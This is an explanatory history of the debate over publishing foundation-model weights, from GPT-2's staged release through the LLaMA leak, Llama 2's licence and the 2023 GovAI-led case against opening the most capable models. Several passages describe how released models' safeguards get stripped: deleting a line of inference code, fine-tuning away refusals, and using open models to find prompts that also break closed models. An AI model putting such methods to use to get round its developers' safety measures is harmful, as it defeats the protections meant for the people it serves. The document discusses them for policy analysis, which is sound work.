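# From Publication Norms to the Open-Weights Debate over Foundation Models

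## From GPT-2's staged release to disputes over model weights, 2019–2021

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, such as translation, programming or conversation. Developers disagree about how much of these models to give away. Some keep a model on their own servers and let outsiders use it through a website or a paid interface. Others publish the model weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download the model and run it elsewhere. A model released this way is called open-weight, though many writers loosely call it "open source". The open-weights debate, which took its present form around 2023, is about whether the most capable models should be released this way.

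The debate over open weights grew out of an older one about publication norms, the shared expectations about what AI researchers should publish, when and to whom. For years, researchers were usually expected to publish the paper, the code and often the trained model. In February 2019 OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory, broke with that norm by holding back its language model GPT-2. People then argued about AI publishing in general, but within two years the argument had narrowed to model weights.

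### What a model consists of

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) defines four components that a developer can release or withhold separately. The architecture is the code that specifies the model's layers, the connections between them, and the kinds of input and output it handles. The weights are the numerical values that determine how an input becomes an output. Training code defines the architecture and runs the algorithm that adjusts the weights, and inference code runs the finished model. A model computes *y* = *f*(*x*; *θ*), where *x* is the input, *y* the output, *f* the architecture and *θ* the weights. Training searches for a good *θ*, and inference evaluates *f* with the *θ* that training found.

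Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of training a leading model in 2023 at $10–100 million, while running a finished model or fine-tuning it (training it further to change its behavior) costs very little by comparison. An outsider with the training code but not the weights must still pay for training, which few can afford. With the weights and the architecture, they would need only inference code, which is easy to write because it need not match the developer's version and ChatGPT can produce it. The weights are also easy to copy, since they usually fit in less than 256 gigabytes.

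Anyone who has the weights can also alter the model. Some safeguards are in the inference code, outside the weights, so users can remove them by editing that code. For example, deleting one line disables the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Deeper changes require fine-tuning, which Seger and colleagues think someone can do with the knowledge from a graduate-level machine learning course.

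### The range of release options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases from 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access, several of which fall between secrecy and full publication.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected samples | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | One version after another, with time to watch for harm in between | GPT-2 |
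| Hosted | Simple input and output on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| API (application programming interface) | Queries from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every component, including the training data | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Staged release fits the scale awkwardly because it is more a timetable than a kind of access. It can also fail partway, as it did in 2022, when Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

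In what researchers call structured access, people use a model through an interface that the developer controls, mainly an API. The developer can then track activity, limit the rate of queries and cut off users. With gated download, the developer instead vets applicants and gives the weights to those it approves. Solaiman thought gating had some value as a barrier but was unreliable for downloads, because an approved researcher can send the files to someone else.

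Solaiman's trade-off applies at every point on the scale from closed to open release. Openness makes outside audits and research easier but misuse harder to control, while closedness concentrates power in the few organisations rich enough to build large models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (James Zhang, 2026) emphasises a single boundary, the point where the weights become public and the developer can no longer update filters, monitor use or shut the model down. The dispute over GPT-2 covered a much wider range of issues.

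### GPT-2 and the argument over publishing

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Training it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages enabled it to continue a prompt with paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. With *Better language models and their implications* (2019), dated 14 February, OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model but withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to gain time for a discussion.

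The experiment became a staged release, described in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI released a model with 124 million parameters in February 2019, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. (OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.) OpenAI planned to use findings from each model to inform its decision about the next. Meanwhile, four institutions, including Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, studied how people might misuse the larger models and how to detect text the models generated.

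Academic language researchers mostly disliked the decision. Within a day, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that their two main complaints were that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except publicity. In tweets that Packt Hub collected, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility, and Mark Riedl wrote that withholding the model exaggerated its importance and prevented replication. These objections are in tension, because if GPT-2 was nothing special, researchers lost little by not having it.

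Hugh Zhang (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, made a more careful case. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Zhang argued that restricting access is the only protection against destructive technologies, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once the public knows what they can do, so publicity protects people better than secrecy. People had learned to doubt photographs and would learn to doubt text. Zhang also found OpenAI's samples too incoherent for direct misuse, citing a unicorn story in which the animals have one horn and then four. This argument weakened after Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed out that Zhang had linked to the wrong page of raw samples. In the corrected article, Zhang acknowledged that the raw samples were much closer in quality to the hand-picked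 ones. Zhang also allowed that a short delay might be wise for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, provided that OpenAI committed to a release date.

*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, defended OpenAI. It argued that the Photoshop comparison understates the change, because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

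### The replications, and what OpenAI found

The time gained by the delay depended on how hard GPT-2 was to copy. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, described training a model of the same size in about 200 hours of work, with €600–800 of cloud spending and specialised chips that Google lent for free. Leahy planned to release it on 1 July 2019 unless someone offered a convincing reason not to, but kept it private after discussions with other researchers. The model also performed much worse than GPT-2. In an *Addendum*, Leahy gave its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as 43.79 on one standard test where GPT-2 scored 18.67, and as 109.47 on another where GPT-2 scored 8.63. Leahy had matched GPT-2's size and used at least as much hardware, but the model still fell short because details of the training setup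 mattered.

Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University got further. In August they reported in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. They released the weights, arguing that many others could do the same and that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

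OpenAI's delay therefore kept a comparable model off the public internet for about six months from February. Falling costs would have ended the delay's effect before long anyway. By 2024, anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for around $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024).

OpenAI completed its staged release in November, even though others had already released larger models, because it wanted to give the field a full test case. Its findings gave some support to both camps. Survey participants at Cornell rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one, so the last increase in size added little credibility. The Middlebury group showed that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 generate propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent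 of the full model's output, but a few months earlier OpenAI had written that a deployed system would probably need 99.9 per cent or better.

Solaiman and colleagues looked for misuse and found people discussing spam and phishing on public forums, but no sign that anyone was writing the code. This is weak evidence in either direction, because monitoring forums reveals amateurs, and they admit that state-backed groups are much harder to observe. The largest model was also unavailable for most of the period, which limited the chance to misuse it. The nine months did show that a laboratory cannot run a staged release by itself. OpenAI could seldom find out how far other groups' replications had got, so Solaiman and colleagues asked for better communication between laboratories, frameworks for weighing risks, and easier ways to share models with outside testers. *On the Opportunities and Risks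 of Foundation Models* (2021) also proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, since testers picked by a developer may fear losing their place if they publish unflattering results.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, tried to turn the experience into general norms. It co-hosted a discussion with OpenAI in March 2019 and published *Managing the Risks of AI Research* in May 2021. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* made six recommendations. It asked researchers to disclose and discuss the possible harmful consequences of their work, and research leaders to review those consequences early in a project and credit staff who noticed them. It also asked conferences and journals to consider the consequences in peer review. This advice was for people who write, supervise and review papers, but OpenAI had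 meanwhile shown that a developer could publish a paper while withholding the model.

### GPT-3 and EleutherAI

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. A paper described how it worked and how well it performed, but the model itself was available only through an API. Solaiman notes that the API at first allowed users only to send queries. OpenAI cited safety as the reason for this arrangement, and a commentary in Reboot observed that it was also lucrative.

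The findings were now public, and the dispute was about the weights because training had become much more expensive. A reader of the GPT-2 paper with $50,000 could build something close to GPT-2, whereas training GPT-3 would have cost at least $4.6 million, according to an estimate cited by Seger and colleagues. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe had asked in general terms whether publishing AI research benefits attackers or defenders. For GPT-3, the answer could be different for the paper and for the weights.

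EleutherAI was the most direct response. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started the group in July 2020 on Discord, a chat platform, to build an open copy of GPT-3 with other volunteers. Leahy had kept the Munich model private a year earlier. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) write in *EleutherAI* that most early members were software engineers and hobbyists from outside academic machine learning. The group released the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, at the end of 2020, then GPT-Neo (up to 2.7 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) in 2021. GPT-NeoX-20B followed in early 2022 and was then the largest English language model that anyone could download.

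In a post explaining the project, EleutherAI gave three reasons for releasing such a model. First, some safety research, above all interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), needs the weights, and researchers with little money had no other way to get them. Leahy gave VentureBeat much the same reason, and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI later wrote in a statement for the US Senate that withholding GPT-3 had stifled research on the technology's limitations and biases. Second, EleutherAI argued that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 came with the paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build. Rich actors, whom it considered the dangerous ones, would copy the model regardless. Third, it said society was vulnerable to disinformation long before language models existed. On this view, putting a model behind a commercial API was security theatre that cost large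 companies almost nothing.

The first two reasons conflict. If poorly funded academics could not study GPT-3 without being given the weights, then keeping the weights private also kept them from poorly funded people who meant harm. EleutherAI answered that such people would do very little of the total damage, but the post offers no data for this guess about attackers. Training was also still a barrier, since a year and a half of work by EleutherAI's volunteers, using donated computing, produced a model about a ninth of GPT-3's size. This weakens the post's argument that if such a group can build a GPT-3-like model, almost anyone can.

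The charge of theatre is harder to assess, because safety and commercial advantage both favoured the API. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which came out in a 2026 lawsuit and is quoted by Willison (2026), chief executive Sam Altman proposed releasing a model of roughly GPT-3's ability that could run on consumer hardware, partly to discourage others from releasing similar models. The email suggests that by 2022 OpenAI no longer regarded weights at GPT-3's level as too dangerous to publish, but it does not show what motivated the decision in 2020.

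EleutherAI did not want to publish everything. It was confident about models of GPT-3's scale because GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe. But it wrote that it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, since nobody could know what such a system might be able to do.

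## Meta's OPT-175B and LLaMA releases and the LLaMA leak, 2022–2023

By early 2022 EleutherAI had trained a model with 20 billion parameters, but Meta, Facebook's parent company, could afford to match GPT-3's 175 billion. In May 2022 it announced OPT-175B, a model of that size, and let approved researchers download the weights. In February 2023 it offered a smaller and stronger model, LLaMA, in the same way. LLaMA's weights leaked onto the public internet about a week later.

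### OPT-175B

In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) set out to match GPT-3. They took most of the training settings from OpenAI's paper and scored about the same as GPT-3 on 10 of 16 standard language tests. Anyone could download the smaller versions, which ranged from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Meta limited the full model to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories, who had to apply for it. Its *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) allowed only noncommercial research and banned military and nuclear uses, surveillance and biometric processing.

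Meta's staff checked each application by hand, favouring people who had published before, wrote from an institutional email address and described their project in detail. By late July, Meta (2022) had received more than 4,500 requests and granted 668, or about 15 per cent. Each successful applicant got a download link.

Meta's argument for sharing the model was close to EleutherAI's. According to *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), closed access slowed efforts to make large models more robust and less biased or toxic, and left the design of protections to the few organisations rich enough to have such models. Closed access also limited the OPT team's own comparison with GPT-3. In one test of detecting racist and sexist statements, OPT-175B scored 0.759 out of 1 and GPT-3 scored 0.354, but Zhang and colleagues could only query GPT-3 through OpenAI's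 API, so they could not tell how much of the gap came from safety controls that OpenAI might have added. They also failed to reproduce one of GPT-3's published results through the API.

Meta also published the training logbook, citing the Partnership on AI's advice on disclosure. The training run took about two months on 992 specialised chips, and hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts. When the training error rose sharply, the engineers lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and resumed from an earlier saved copy. Papers usually omit such details, and Connor Leahy's weak copy of GPT-2 had shown how much they matter.

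The team reported that OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 did. They had made no attempt to fix this, because they aimed to replicate GPT-3. *OPT* called the technology "premature for commercial deployment" and said the noncommercial licence would direct work towards measuring its limitations first.

OPT-175B did little to test Meta's access restrictions, because few outsiders could have used a stolen copy. Meta's code needed 16 V100s, a type of data-centre chip, to run the model. *GPT-Free* quotes Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who would have loved to use the model but pointed out that few research labs had the infrastructure.

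Two other developers released models in 2022 that anyone could download. BigScience, a research collaboration coordinated by Hugging Face, published the 176-billion-parameter language model BLOOM in July. Its licence prohibited a list of harmful uses and required anyone who passed the model on to impose the same prohibitions. Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights in August under a similar licence. Developers could then generate images on their own machines and modify the model. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, credits that release with starting the wave of interest in generative AI that ChatGPT then accelerated. These licences give developers grounds to sue over a breach but no way to detect one on someone's home computer.

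### LLaMA and the torrent

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA*, dated 24 February 2023, announced models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta again used a noncommercial licence, and decided on access case by case.

Meta deliberately made LLaMA small. Earlier researchers had looked for the best model they could train with a fixed amount of compute. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, also considered the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which favours a smaller model trained for longer. They trained even the smallest version on a trillion tokens (pieces of words), whereas the whole OPT corpus had about 180 billion. The 13-billion-parameter version ran on a single V100 GPU and beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of its size, including five of the seven common-sense tests for which both had scores. Meta wanted to help researchers who lacked large computers,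 but the small size also made the model practical for anyone else who obtained a copy.

The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on the forum 4chan on 3 March. People downloading a torrent share pieces of the files with one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described the leak as the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

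According to Shawn Presser, a researcher who posts as shawwn, the leaker had accidentally left a working Meta download link in the torrent, and Meta disabled it within two hours after Presser publicized it. Presser said that about 90 minutes later, a full copy of LLaMA was up on a commercial storage service with free downloads. On 20 March, Meta sent GitHub, a code-sharing site, a *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) asking it to take down Presser's download repository, and GitHub applied the request to all 403 repositories in its network of copies. This made LLaMA harder to find on GitHub but did not affect the torrent or the copies people had already downloaded.

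Presser thought Meta could identify the leaker from the link, since it had probably generated a separate one for each applicant. That might deter future leakers, but a single leak permanently ends the developer's control over who has the weights. If each of *n* recipients independently leaks with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With the 668 recipients that OPT-175B had by July 2022, and a one-in-a-thousand chance for each, that is about 49 per cent. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, but it shows why a developer that shares weights with many outside researchers takes a substantial risk of a public leak, even if it screens each of them carefully.

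Meta did not deny the leak, and said its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said the model was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but available to every malicious actor who looked for it. The public soon had more access than he suggested, as hobbyists took up the model within days, but law-abiding companies still could not build products on it.

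### Small files and cheap adaptation

A leaked model matters more if people can run it. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on a MacBook. It used quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits each, 7 billion weights take up about 3.5 gigabytes plus overhead. Willison reported files of 4 gigabytes for the 7-billion-weight version and just under 8 for the 13-billion one, and had both running on a laptop by 11 March. Others got the smaller model working on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, on 12 March and on a phone the next day.

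The phone took 26 seconds per token, so these were stunts more than useful tools. Slashdot's *You Can Now Run a GPT-3 Level AI Model On Your Laptop* quoted a hands-on tester who found the compressed 7-billion-parameter model very impressive for a MacBook but not as good as ChatGPT. LLaMA was also awkward to use because it continued text and did not reliably answer questions. Presser had to change the settings in Meta's sample code before it wrote anything good.

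In *Alpaca*, published on 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University showed how cheaply someone could fix the question-answering problem. They started with 175 human-written instructions, each with a sample answer, and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, produce 52,000 more examples in the same style for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these examples for three hours on eight rented chips, which cost less than $100. In a blind comparison of the two models' answers, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times.

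That result somewhat overstates Alpaca's quality. The judges were five student co-authors, the test covered single questions and not conversations, and Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003. The $600 also excludes the larger cost of training LLaMA, which Meta had already paid. The 65-billion-parameter version alone occupied 2,048 chips for about three weeks. Alpaca also exposed a gap in structured access. OpenAI never released text-davinci-003's weights, and its terms prohibited using the model to develop competing models, but the Stanford team could still copy much of its behaviour by paying for its answers.

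Stanford built Alpaca on a copy of LLaMA it got from Meta, but the leak let others repeat the work without asking Meta. The Stanford team published its recipe and data, and asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights. It reasoned that the recipe was so simple that releasing the data, code and weights as well would add little risk. By 16 March, the company Replicate had trained its own copy of Alpaca and posted step-by-step instructions, as Willison (2023) noted in *Train and run Stanford Alpaca on your own machine*.

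The team also put a demo online, with a filter for harmful content and a hidden statistical watermark in the text so that others could detect it. According to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), the team took the demo down on 21 March because of hosting costs and because the filter was inadequate. The code stayed public, so anyone could still rebuild the model at home without the filter or watermark.

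### The senators' letter

On 6 June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and senior Republican of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They accused Meta of releasing LLaMA without meaningfully assessing the risk, when it should have known that the model would spread, and of doing little to stop the model from helping with crime. As an example, they said that ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be from someone's son and begging for money, while LLaMA wrote it. They also found Meta's documentation thin compared with what OpenAI had published about GPT-4. They asked, among other things, how many researchers Meta had approved, why it had not used an API instead, and whether it had any policy on which models were too capable to release.

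The senators' strongest charge is that Meta should have foreseen the leak. Somebody had leaked Stable Diffusion's weights only seven months earlier, and weights shared with hundreds of recipients were always likely to get out. The comparison with ChatGPT is less fair, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests and LLaMA was a raw model meant for research. The senators also had little evidence that LLaMA had caused harm. They cited people automating their Tinder conversations and Alpaca's wrong and troubling answers, and they admitted that the full scope of abuse "remains to be seen". They had more evidence of harm from Stable Diffusion, which people had used to make pornographic fakes of real people. They also accepted much of the case for openness, including that outsiders can find and fix weaknesses and that closed models could entrench a few large firms.

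Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but told Meta's staff that the company remained committed to open science. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, did not consider the release an unacceptable risk, because LLaMA was weaker than the best closed models and not dramatically larger than EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B. A research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates government had since published Falcon, which Manning thought was better, so withholding LLaMA would have made little difference. Manning preferred to regulate how people use a technology rather than whether they can get it. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was building an open replica of LLaMA's training data, said that spammers would not bother with language models because they had much cheaper methods.

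Prakash, who had built a widely used spam filter, was probably right about bulk spam in 2023. But the letter's example was a fake relative asking for money. Fluent text helps more in that kind of scam, and a small model costs almost nothing to run on a laptop. Manning's point about Falcon is better, though it depends on other developers continuing to publish, which LLaMA's popularity gave them a reason to do.

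Some supporters of openness, by contrast, expected the leak to push developers into building safeguards, Fortune (2023) reported in March. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which kept its own models closed, instead saw a "race to the bottom" in which companies would compete by giving away ever more. Meta's next release offered some support for both views.

### Llama 2 and the words "open source"

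On 18 July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 for commercial as well as research use. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) described models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The largest scored 68.9 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, close to GPT-3.5's 70.0, but was much worse at programming. This time Meta also released chat versions that it had trained to refuse harmful requests, and had human raters check their responses to about 2,000 hostile prompts. It delayed a 34-billion-parameter version because the team had not had time to red-team it sufficiently (test it by trying to provoke harmful output).

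This was a real change from LLaMA, whose documentation the senators had criticised. But Meta released the untuned models alongside the chat versions, so users who did not want the refusals could start from those. Meta no longer tried to restrict the weights to researchers, and relied more on safety training and licence terms.

Those terms were mainly a problem for competitors. The licence forbade using Llama 2 to train other language models, and any service with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, according to The Register's *Metas Llama 2 is not open source* (2023). *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (Robison, 2023) presented the conditions as a way to exclude competitors.

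Meta nevertheless called Llama 2 open source. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected because that definition bars licences from discriminating against people, groups or fields of work. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Initiative welcomed the wider access but said Meta had confused open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". The user limit discriminated between companies, and Meta's policy ruled out some fields, including critical infrastructure. According to The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog*, the Initiative compared Llama 2 with Linux, the free operating-system kernel, which runs in medical devices and aircraft because it has no such ban. EleutherAI agreed with the Initiative, though it praised Llama 2's licence as Meta's most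 permissive yet.

By this standard BLOOM was not open source either, because its licence also restricted how the model could be used. But BLOOM's restrictions were meant to prevent harm, while the 700-million-user limit protected Meta's business and had no evident connection with safety.

The objection did not change Meta's licensing. The Open Source Initiative repeated it in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, and a commenter there pointed out that the licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, excluded Europeans from its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

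## The 2023 GovAI-led case against opening the most capable models

In September 2023, two months after Meta published Llama 2, Elizabeth Seger and 21 co-authors argued that developers should keep the weights of some future models private. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group in Oxford, led the work. Seger and colleagues call a model "open-source" if the public can download its architecture and weights for free. Their definition ignores licence terms because a licence will not deter someone who plans serious harm.

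The GovAI-led team argues that some future models could enable extreme harm, that publishing the weights of such models would probably help attackers more than defenders, and that developers can get much of the benefit of openness in other ways. They conclude that some highly capable models should stay unpublished, "at least initially".

### A claim about some future models

Seger and colleagues thought openness had so far brought large net benefits to most software and AI development, and limited their concern to models that perform a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a person or better. In a footnote, they say they are not claiming that existing models were already too risky, and they decline to predict how risky the next generation would be. They also thought a model too dangerous to publish at first might become safe to publish once defences improved. According to a notice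 on the first page, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

Elsewhere in the paper, though, they call it prudent to assume that the next generation could pose extreme risks. The two passages are consistent, since taking precautions doesn't require a forecast, but the authors never name a level of capability at which a developer should stop. Seger acknowledged the difficulty in a 2024 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*. Most people at the workshops Seger attended could imagine a model that nobody should be able to download, but they disagreed about how capable it would have to be and when it might arrive. Without a threshold, agreeing that such a model could exist commits a developer to very little. The practical question is how developers should test a model before they release it.

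Seger and colleagues use "extreme harm" to mean significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society, for example through biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. Their evidence was preliminary. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts and found that a language model without safeguards could help someone misuse biology more than the internet alone would. The company thought the effect was probably small in 2023 but could become serious in two to three years.

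An attacker would not need much money to run an openly released model. Seger and colleagues estimate that training the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while renting the hardware to run it cost about $4 an hour. An attacker who needs to find only one critical vulnerability might need only a few runs.

### Software bugs and model flaws

Supporters of openness often appeal to open-source software, where publishing code and disclosing its flaws usually improves security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned AI researchers against applying this lesson to their own field. They listed five factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more, and Seger and colleagues apply these factors to AI models.

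| Factor | Bug in ordinary software | Flaw in an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual possession: would people get the knowledge anyway? | Attackers can often find the bug themselves, so disclosure tells them little | Few attackers could train the model, so its release gives them much more to work with |
| Absorption and application: can people use the knowledge? | Some bugs take skill to exploit, but ready-made attack code makes others easy | Running the model is cheap, and a growing number of people know how to fine-tune it |
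| Resources for finding solutions: how many more people will work on a defence? | The vendor and many outside programmers can help | Many people can look for flaws, but research on fixes is slow and expensive |
| Availability of effective solutions: does a good fix exist? | A patch often takes only weeks and usually removes the bug completely | Nobody fully understands how the model works inside, so fixes tend to be partial |
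| Cost of spreading solutions: will the fix reach everyone? | Automatic updates deliver it | The developer cannot update other people's copies, and some users will not want the fix |

Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly concerned with weaknesses in society, which are harder to fix than weaknesses in code. For example, criminals had used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Software that detects fake voices might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and screening calls would require surveillance and raise false alarms.

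Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Seger and colleagues describe this as a conclusion about increasingly capable and complex models, which goes somewhat beyond the original argument. They also call it tentative, because the balance varies with the model, its use and the components released. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only security, leaving out benefits such as scientific progress and economic growth, which could justify publishing something that makes misuse easier.

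Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common defence of publication, that the most dangerous actors, such as states running disinformation campaigns, could do the research themselves. They grant that this is possible, but reply that researchers should consider all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable. Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use the knowledge but could not have produced it. For model weights, this means people who can run and adapt a model but cannot afford to train one.

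The other defence is that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ignore this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. But a single company cannot make that decision for its competitors, so the advice works only if developers coordinate or governments make rules.

### Why a release is hard to undo

Outsiders can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, so a model that behaves safely in the developer's tests may not do so after release. With an API, the developer can at least inspect the data customers use for fine-tuning. Seger and colleagues add that published weights can also help people attack closed models. Researchers had used open models to find prompts that also defeated the safeguards of GPT-4 and other closed systems.

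Developers can publish a corrected version of an open model, but they cannot make anyone use it. Even with ordinary software, people often fail to install updates that would protect them. A safety update may also remove something the user wants, so someone who makes nude art or illegal images with an image generator has a reason to keep the old version. Companies can also unknowingly spread a flaw by building products on a model that contains it.

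Seger said in the interview that people often overstate how irreversible a release is. If Hugging Face and GitHub removed a model, most people would find it hard to get. LLaMA's leak supports a weaker version of this, since Meta's takedown request made the model harder to find on GitHub but left the torrent working. Removal could therefore reduce casual misuse, such as making fake nude images of someone, but would not stop a determined group seeking a weapon. Seger also expected more leaks and warned against relying on release rules alone.

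### The benefits of openness and their substitutes

Seger and colleagues consider three benefits of openness: outside evaluation, faster progress and wider control over AI. They propose substitutes for each.

Outside evaluation matters most for complex safety problems, such as abilities that nobody discovers until months after release. Investigators may need to fine-tune a model in many ways to find these abilities. Seger and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and giving auditors either a gated download or a research API with deeper access than ordinary customers get. Developers could also pay members of the public who report safety failures.

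"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" acknowledges weaknesses in its proposed alternatives to open release. Approved users can leak the weights, APIs may restrict fine-tuning, and developers may choose friendly auditors. Staged release delays the benefits and lets rivals win customers. OpenAI offered $20,000 in API credits as prizes for reporting problems with ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions, but they seemed to reveal few that its own testers had missed.

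Openness speeds up progress most in new applications, because outside developers can adapt a model and test it in their own products. It does less to advance the most capable models, since few outsiders have the necessary computing power, data and staff. Seger and colleagues also question whether faster progress at the frontier is always a benefit.

Safety researchers can do some of their work through an API, but interpretability research needs nearly full access to a model. EleutherAI had given this as a reason to publish weights. Seger and colleagues answer that interpretability methods were not yet mature enough for the largest models, so lack of access was not holding the research back. This answer weakens as the methods improve.

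Seger and colleagues propose that application developers use plugins, which connect a model to other services, and gated downloads with identity checks. Researchers would use research APIs, but these did not yet fully exist. A company deciding who gets access might favour researchers who serve its interests, so they suggest an independent body could decide instead. They accept that these substitutes may not recover everything lost by keeping the weights private.

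The third benefit is that openness could stop a few companies from controlling AI. Seger and colleagues agree that publishing weights gives outside developers more influence over how people adapt and use models. It also spreads some of the profits, because users don't have to pay the developer. But it gives the general public little say in how companies build and release AI, or in how governments regulate it. It can even strengthen the original developer, which can use outsiders' improvements and hire people who already know its tools.

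The proposed substitutes include citizens' assemblies, democratically selected oversight boards, government regulation, and a "golden share" that can outvote all others and is held by a trust under public control. These could give the public more influence over AI companies than downloading the weights would. But they are poor substitutes for the independence that weights provide, because nobody gets a model they can run without the company's permission. Most also need the company's cooperation. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors, and that the industry might gain too much influence over its regulators.

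### The five recommendations

Seger and colleagues make five recommendations:

1. Developers and governments should accept that opening certain very capable models would be too dangerous, at least at first.
2. Developers should assess the risks rigorously before opening a model, including the ways others might fine-tune or otherwise alter it.
3. Developers should consider less risky ways to achieve the same goals, such as staged release and access for researchers and auditors.
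4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should together write detailed standards for when to release each component of a model.
5. Governments should oversee open models and enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough.

Governments could enforce such measures through liability law or through regulation. Courts can impose liability only after a release, when the developer can no longer recall the weights. Regulators can act earlier, but their rules cost more to follow. Seger and colleagues do not recommend a particular mix.

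### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

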